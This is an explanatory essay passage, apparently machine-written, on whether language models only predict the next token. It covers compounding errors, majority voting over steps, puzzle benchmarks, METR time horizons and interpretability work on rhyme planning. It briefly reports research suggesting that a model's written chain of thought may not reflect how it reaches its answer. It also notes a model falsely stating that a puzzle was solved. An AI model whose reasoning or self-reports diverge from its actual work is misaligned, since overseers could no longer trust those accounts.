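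None of these rows covers planning a delivery route or proving a new theorem. Texts show some of the steps for such tasks, and a partly correct attempt is often better than nothing, so gradient descent gets more signal than it does on parity. Nobody has proved that training must find the missing steps, or that it must fail.

An experiment could show whether reinforcement learning finds procedures or only makes known ones more common. Researchers would train a model from scratch on text that explains addition and the multiplication table but contains no worked example of long multiplication. They would then reward it for correct products, starting with numbers short enough that it sometimes guesses correctly. Other models would get the same training with worked examples mixed in at various low rates. If the models succeeded only when they had seen such examples, this would support the account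 by Tsilivis and colleagues. A model that succeeded without any, including on longer numbers than it had practised with, would have found a procedure that its training text did not contain. Existing language models are unsuitable for this test because their training text almost certainly explains long multiplication.

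## Whether errors accumulate over a long computation

A model that has learned the right procedure must still carry it out on its own output, sometimes for many thousands of tokens. LeCun's claim that long answers are almost never right is about this stage. If every token independently has a probability e of spoiling the answer for good, all n tokens are correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the probability of success is about 37 percent for 1,000 tokens and 0.005 percent for 10,000. It drops to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, which is 693 here. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore write answers ten times as long with the same chance of success.

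### Uneven and repairable errors

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that some tokens matter much more than others. It assumes that k key tokens go wrong with probability e₁ and the rest with a much lower probability e₂, so an answer is correct with probability

(1 − e₁)ᵏ × (1 − e₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Concentrating the same expected number of errors in a few key tokens barely changes the chance that a long answer is correct. If an answer of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens, each with a 1 percent chance of error, and no errors elsewhere, it is correct 37 percent of the time. Spreading the same expected number of errors evenly over all 10,000 tokens also gives 37 percent. Accuracy falls more slowly with length only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer, as when a proof depends on one good idea however long the write-up is.

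Clusters of errors make a bigger difference. If the average error rate is still 0.1 percent but errors come in runs of ten, a run starts only once in 10,000 tokens, and a text of 1,000 tokens is free of errors about 90 percent of the time instead of 37. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more texts with no errors, because the later errors in a run usually fall in a text that already contains one. This also applies to cascades that a wrong assumption may cause, although *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) suggests that they can lower the probability of an error-free text.

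The other assumption is that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. The wrong token does stay in the text, but the model can write a correction after it. Many answers also have more than one acceptable wording, which is why *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines success as producing an output within some tolerance of a reference answer. So e should count only the errors that permanently spoil an answer, and their rate may be far lower than the rate of all errors.

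### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning because the researchers supply the words and their values.

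Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of still being correct fall below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, did worse when it contained errors. This makes sense for systems that learned to continue text, since a list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had found that models predict the last digit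 of an answer better when given the correct earlier digits.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this effect with a simple formula. If every earlier mistake adds c to the probability of an error at each later step, the error rate at step t is roughly

q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the rate when all the earlier steps are correct. With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, the rate is 0.27 percent at step 100 and 2 percent at step 300. These values are only illustrative, as the paper does not fit the formula to data.

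So actual results can be worse than LeCun's formula predicts. However, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons: the reinforcement learning rewards success at the task more than continuing the text, and the models work out each turn afresh because the earlier chains of thought are no longer in the context.

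Telling a model to check its earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks soon filled their context windows. Qwen3 models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks. Removing old turns from the context worked better, and is possible here because the model needs only the latest total.

In another test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even the largest model could not reliably add more than about six numbers. The table shows the longest lists that some 2025 reasoning models added correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

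| Model | Numbers added |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per number, and each number takes at least one token and usually several. This is an easy task, and the result is weak evidence about harder ones, but it shows that a chain of thought can stay accurate for a long time.

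### The puzzle experiments

The best-known evidence of long computations breaking down is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. It tests reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had 25 attempts at each size and could generally write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

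Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With eight disks, which takes 255 moves, nearly all the solutions in its chain of thought were wrong. A constant error rate per move would not produce such a steep fall, because a model that was right 95 percent of the time on 31 moves would still be right about 66 percent of the time on 255.

The position of the first error doesn't fit a constant error rate either. With ten disks, the model made more than 100 correct moves, but with twelve it failed before move 50. In River Crossing, where actors and their agents have to share a small boat, it failed after about four moves of a puzzle that takes only eleven. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of this puzzle with larger groups, so the model may rarely have seen them in training. As the puzzles neared the size at which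 models failed, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short reply written largely by Claude Opus, argues that these failures mostly reflect the design of the tests. A move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. In someone else's replication, a model stopped listing moves because the list was getting too long. The original paper also marked models as wrong on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a three-person boat can carry at most five pairs across under the rules, but the tests included puzzles with six or more pairs.

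Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the unsolvable puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks. Their main result does not depend on those puzzles. The models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before the answer reached any length limit. Lawsen agrees that most models failed before nine disks, and suggests that they cut their answers short. Cutting answers short could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move early in it.

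Lawsen's better point is that models can often write a program for a puzzle that they can't solve move by move. When he asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks, they nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to estimate the success rate precisely, but the result fits Shojaee and colleagues' finding that putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help the models get further. The models seem to know the procedure but fail to execute it, which is also how Sinha and colleagues interpret the puzzle results.

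Random choice of tokens is not the main cause of these failures. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 percent of the eight-disk puzzles with random sampling and none when it always took the most probable token.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a permanent error. The small model Qwen3-4B was given a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 127 moves to solve. It made 22 correct moves, then tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It made another 40 moves without correcting the mistake, and its output stated at move 63 that all the disks were in place.

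### Voting on every step

Even if a model never notices its own mistakes, a program around it can remove most of them by asking for the same step three times and keeping the majority answer. If the attempts are independent and each is wrong with probability e, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³ ≈ 3e²

With e = 0.001, voting lowers the error rate per step to about 3 in a million. A 10,000-step computation is then correct about 97 percent of the time, compared with 0.005 percent without voting, but it takes three times as much compute.

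In lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann proposed running several copies of an unreliable component and taking a majority vote. The parts that count the votes could fail too, so he had to show that errors do not build up as long as each part fails rarely enough. This is much less of a problem with a language model, because an ordinary program counts the votes.

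Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not write a long chain of thought before answering. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The program passed the answer that won the vote to the next call, so the model never saw the long history of the puzzle.

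Instead of a fixed number of attempts, the program kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + (e / (1 − e))ᵏ)

With e = 0.001 and k = 3, the error rate per step is about one in a billion, and all million steps are correct 99.9 percent of the time. A simple majority of three would succeed only about 4 percent of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer computation needs only slightly more votes per step.

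The program also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was around 0.1 percent for shorter answers but rose to about 10 percent for those over roughly 700 tokens. With these measures, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

This result is a clear counterexample to the claim that a small error rate must ruin a long computation. The researchers changed only how they called the model, not the model itself. But the program kept track of the position, and the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. Meyerson and colleagues present the result as a test of execution and leave finding a strategy to future work.

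The method depends on dividing the task into small steps. If one call has to produce many moves, two attempts rarely agree on all of them, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### Where voting fails

Voting depends on errors differing between attempts. Suppose that at one step the model gives the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time and the right answer 40 percent of the time. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong one wins 77 percent of the time, and with a lead of ten it wins 98 percent of the time. Requiring a larger lead makes the result worse, and one such step is enough to ruin a computation of a million steps.

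In a 10,000-step trial by Meyerson and colleagues, no step went wrong in both of two runs, which suggested that errors were close to independent. But in the full experiment, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than independence would predict, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers suggest rewording the prompt between attempts or using several different models to make shared errors less likely.

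Voting helped Sinha and colleagues much less, improving accuracy only slightly. In each turn of the running total, they sampled many answers from Gemma 3 12B and took the majority, using about as many tokens as a chain of thought would. One likely reason for the small gain is that every attempt read the same history, including any earlier mistakes, whereas each call in the million-step experiment started from a short description of the current position.

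Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Two good paragraphs of a legal argument can differ in every sentence. Voting can't detect a mistake in the plan either, because every attempt would follow the same plan.

Voting is unnecessary when a program can test a step directly. If a test catches 99 percent of wrong answers and the model tries again whenever an answer fails, the error rate falls by a factor of about 100. Code and formal proofs allow such tests, at least in part. Many other tasks have no reliable way to check a step until much later, if at all.

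### One answer or a loop

Qiao and colleagues tested whether short steps help even without voting or checking. They used 100 arithmetic expressions at each of 13 lengths, ranging from 1 to 30 operators. In the one-shot condition, the model received the whole expression and could reason in writing before answering. In the other condition, it worked in a loop with an external memory, as in their theory of agents. One call to the model chose the next operator, a simple tool looked up the two numbers next to it, a second call calculated the result, and another tool wrote the result back into the expression.

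For example, the loop turned 15/5 + 19/3 into 3 + 19/3, then reduced 19/3 to a fraction, and then added the two numbers to get 28/3. This took three rounds and six calls. The tools did no arithmetic or checking.

GLM4.5-air got 72.92 percent of the expressions right in one shot and 83.38 percent in the loop.

| Cause of failure (GLM4.5-air) | One shot | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong order of operations or wrong arithmetic | 341 | 126 |
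| Cut-off or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |
| Total | 352 | 216 |

The loop's advantage over the one-shot answer grew with the length of the expression. At 30 operators, the loop was ahead by 35 percentage points for GLM4.5-air, 23 for Llama3.1-8B and 18 for Qwen3-8B. On short expressions it did no better, and sometimes worse, because each additional call can introduce an error. A wrong result also goes into the memory and affects every later round. The loop therefore still accumulates errors, but e is lower because each step is easier.

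The comparison is not entirely even, because the loop could use more tokens. A one-shot answer was limited to 1,024 tokens, while each call in the loop could use 512, for a total of up to 30,720 on an expression with 30 operators. The lower limit can't directly account for most of GLM4.5-air's one-shot errors, since only 11 of the 352 came from cut-off or badly formatted output. But the test does not show how the models would have done with a much longer chain of thought.

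### Task length in METR's measurements

These experiments use artificial tasks with one right answer at every step. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on longer practical tasks, mostly in software. It rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent results by up to 20 percent. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

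A model that made one permanent error per 1,000 tokens would succeed at least half the time only on tasks of up to 693 tokens. Software work that takes a person several hours almost certainly requires many more. If it took 100,000 tokens, a model that succeeded half the time could make at most about 7 permanent errors per million tokens. Models that succeed this often on such tasks must either make very few serious errors or repair most of the ones they make.

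METR's figures cannot show which, because they measure tasks in human time, not tokens. A model may need fewer tokens for a task that takes a person all day than for one that takes minutes. In software tasks, it can often also correct its mistakes by running its code, reading the error message and trying again. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, and a model that never finds the right approach fails even if it executes every step correctly. Sinha and colleagues show that slight improvements in accuracy per step from one model to the next would produce a rising time horizon, but so would better planning, more knowledge or more frequent repairs.

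## Whether the training objective tells us what a trained model does

Longer time horizons show that models can complete longer tasks, but not how they do it. People who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" usually answer that question by pointing to its training. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. The model's developers trained it only to predict the next token.
2. A model trained only to predict the next token can only reproduce surface patterns in its training text.
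3. So this model only reproduces surface patterns.

Surface patterns are regularities in how words appear together. A model trained on many copies of "7 × 8 = 56" can complete that equation from a surface pattern, but it needs a procedure to multiply two numbers whose product never appeared in its training data.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true. The second premise is a claim about what must happen with any model and any training text, so one exception refutes it. Malach's theorem provides many exceptions. For example, a next-token predictor can learn from worked steps to compute the parity of 100 digits. The training examples include almost none of the possible inputs, and knowing which digits tend to appear together doesn't help, because every digit affects the answer. Results about hand-chosen weights or untrained networks would not refute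 the premise, because it is about what training produces.

Malach's theorem does not rule out the weaker claim that training on ordinary text has in fact produced only surface patterns, because ordinary text leaves out many of the steps the theorem requires. Ruling out that claim would take evidence about trained models.

### Training after next-token prediction

Developers train today's leading models on more than next-token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes one common addition, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several responses to the same prompt, developers train a second model to predict these rankings, and further training makes the language model more likely to write responses that would rank highly. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to write a chain of thought before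 they answer. According to *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), this is how they train the most capable models. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute recent advances in reasoning mainly to combining next-token prediction with this kind of reinforcement learning.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that further training changes what a model is. They use the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started developing it as one, with new colours and moulds. By contrast, many people use the water-displacing spray WD-40 as a lubricant, but its manufacturer doesn't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose, so on this view it is still just a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers adjust them to answer questions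 and give advice.

This is a reasonable account of what language models are for, but it tells us little about how they work. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner, and it was the same paste when it became a toy. Reinforcement learning also starts from a network already shaped by next-token prediction, so a critic could reply that this further training only selects among the surface patterns the network has learned. Rewarding correct answers does not specify how the model finds them, just as rewarding correct predictions does not.

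### What an objective rewards

A training objective scores a model's outputs, so models with different mechanisms can have the same loss. Suppose one model has memorised the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, and another adds them digit by digit. If both always give the right answer with the same confidence, they have the same loss on these sums. Only a question about longer numbers would reveal the difference.

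Millière and Buckner call the mistake in the dismissal the *Redescription Fallacy*, which means concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its operations can also be described in simpler terms. A piano can produce harmony even though it can be described as a collection of hammers striking strings. The inference would be valid only with evidence that a system of that kind cannot have the ability. Millière and Buckner don't conclude that language models have the disputed abilities, and they think that settling many of these disputes depends on experiments on the behaviour and inner workings of trained models.

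The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about people. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone solving a maths problem is not thinking about either. The essay also describes research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text with a limited line length. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. Claude represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions on coiled curves in six dimensions and compares them by rotating the curves, a method nobody could have worked out from the training objective alone.

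The objective can also reward abilities that the people who wrote the training text did not need. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a text that lists the product of two prime numbers and then the primes. As with Lin and colleagues' logical formulas, continuing the text is harder than writing it. A writer can multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that reads 8,633 has to factor it to predict the primes. Human ability therefore does not limit what the objective rewards.

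Training doesn't necessarily produce these abilities, and Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. Some commenters accepted his point about the objective but not the conclusions he draws from it. One noted that the post's title makes a claim about what the trained models are, but its argument is about the training task. People who dismiss these models as mere next-token predictors make the same inference from the task to the model, but reach a much less flattering conclusion.

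Training a model to predict one token at a time can favour a model that looks beyond the next word. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that if some test can distinguish a model's text from real text, then the model's next-token loss can be reduced.

Suppose 90 percent of the couplets in the training text rhyme, but only half of those that the model generates do. Multiplying the model's probability for every rhyming couplet by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and for every other couplet by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, would correct this. The average loss per couplet would fall by

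0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37

The loss on a couplet is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so if it falls, the model's next-token predictions must have improved. This requires the model to give more probability to words that make a rhyme easier to reach, even early in the line.

Transformers can also prepare for later tokens. As *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains, later positions can use the results of earlier ones through attention, so training adjusts the computation at each position to help with later predictions too. A model could therefore learn to choose a rhyme before it starts the line.

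### Planning a rhyme

A model writing a rhyming couplet may improvise, choosing the rhyme word only when it reaches the end of the line, or plan, choosing the word in advance and writing the rest of the line to fit. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Single units inside a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the researchers trained an auxiliary network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million *features*, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influence each other and the output, then tested the results by strengthening or suppressing features in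 the original model.

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model goes through the intermediate step, although they also found a parallel shortcut that skips it.

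Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing these features at the line break and adding one for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but doing the same at other positions had no effect. In a test on 25 poems, adding a feature for a different word made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time.

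The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. They found planned words in only about half of the poems. The model may improvise in the others, or the auxiliary network may lack the necessary features.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to predict a model's future output is not enough, because one can do that for a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning.

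Hanna and Ameisen tested the open Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always predicted "a". The model with 14 billion weights predicted "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. Suppressing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and strengthening such features helped models that had failed. This kind of planning extends only one word ahead. On couplets, the larger models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found that they seldom planned far ahead.

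*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive and reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also require causal evidence. *Where's the Plan?* replaces a model's internal state at one position with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. If the new line then tends to follow the other rhyme, the model was using the information stored there.

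Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried this and several other tests on four small open models and found no sign of a plan at the line break. Replacing the whole internal state there changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. When Jacopin strengthened the feature for a new rhyme word at the line break, the models nearly always wrote that word as the first word of the line, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin doesn't think this refutes the work on Claude, because these models are much smaller and Jacopin had to find the features in a different way.

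The evidence that models plan rhymes is strong for Claude 3.5 Haiku and mixed for open models. The Claude result alone refutes the claim that language models always choose each word without regard to later ones. If a critic calls planning a rhyme a surface pattern because the model learned it from text, then carrying digits is also a surface pattern when it is learned from written examples. Saying that a model reproduces surface patterns would then no longer be a criticism.

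A model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute for this kind of research. In Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, researchers trained small networks, called probes, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models from their internal activity. The probes could often predict the answer to a multiple-choice question before the chain of thought had ended. This is a reason to doubt that every written step contributes to the result, though by Hanna and Ameisen's standard it does not prove that the model was already using that answer.

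### Traces of the objective

The comparison with evolution also supports the critics. Evolution left people with a taste for sugar and fat that is harmful when food is plentiful. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that next-token training would leave similar traces in language models, which would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

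One such task is to decode a message by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet, a procedure that is the same for every message. McCoy and colleagues used ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", versions with unlikely words such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and the same unlikely words in a jumbled order. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 percent of the jumbled ones. With a less common cipher that moves letters by 12 places, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

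The table gives more of their results for GPT-4. The figures for counting letters are from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), which discusses the same research.

| Task | More likely case | Accuracy | Less likely case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a 13-place cipher | ordinary sentence | 51% | jumbled words | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | result is a likely sentence | 97% | result is an unlikely sequence | 53% |
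| Counting letters | answer is 30 | 97% | answer is 29 | 17% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | most common version | 42% | rare version | 23% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given the input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one output fits a cipher's input, so every other output should have zero probability, but a trained network only estimates how well each output fits. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o worked through a cipher correctly and then wrote "ranker" instead of the meaningless "rakibo". Suppose that, by the model's estimates, "rakibo" fitted the cipher 50 times better but "ranker" was 1,000 times more likely as a piece of text. Combining the two would make "ranker" 20 times more likely overall. These made-up numbers show how a model can largely follow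 the right procedure and still give a familiar wrong answer.

*CipherBank* (2025) similarly found that a range of models were generally better at decrypting familiar material, such as quotations from Shakespeare, than text that resembles private data.

These results are the best evidence that the training objective matters. They do not show that models only reproduce surface patterns, because a model that could only write plausible text would almost never decode jumbled words exactly, and GPT-4 did so 13 percent of the time. McCoy and colleagues say they are claiming only that some cases are harder than others, not that models can't do these tasks. They mostly used simple prompts, which are enough to compare easy and hard cases but not to measure a model's best performance.

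Reinforcement learning weakens the effect of likelihood on performance but doesn't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of OpenAI's o1, found that accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. Earlier models were much worse at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, but o1 got 99.9 percent of the second-letter acronyms right, compared with 100 percent of the ordinary ones. It still used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

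McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may be biased towards likely text when it writes its chain of thought, or towards lines of reasoning whose answers look plausible. They could not check either explanation because OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought from users. They tested a version from 2024, and the effect may be smaller in current models.

### What a solved problem shows

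High exam scores are weak evidence against the claim that models only reproduce text, because the questions and answers may have been in the training data. Millière and Buckner compare this worry to the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that can hold any conversation because its builders have stored a suitable reply to everything a person might say. The machine would seem intelligent but would only be looking up answers.

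An open research problem is a better test because nobody has written down the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open math problem in a single attempt in May 2026. Block's machine could not have done this unless its builders had solved the problem first. The result is strong evidence that such models can do more than repeat answers from their training text.

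The proof is much weaker evidence about how the model found the solution. The model may have combined known techniques, as mathematicians often do, and the finished proof does not show how it chose them. The Quanta essay accepts the result but describes the science of how models reason as far from settled. The result also can't show what next-token prediction achieves by itself, because reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning. To find out whether the model relied on a particular intermediate idea, researchers would have to change its internal representation of that idea and see whether the proof changed. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of test when they replaced a model's representation of Texas with that of California.
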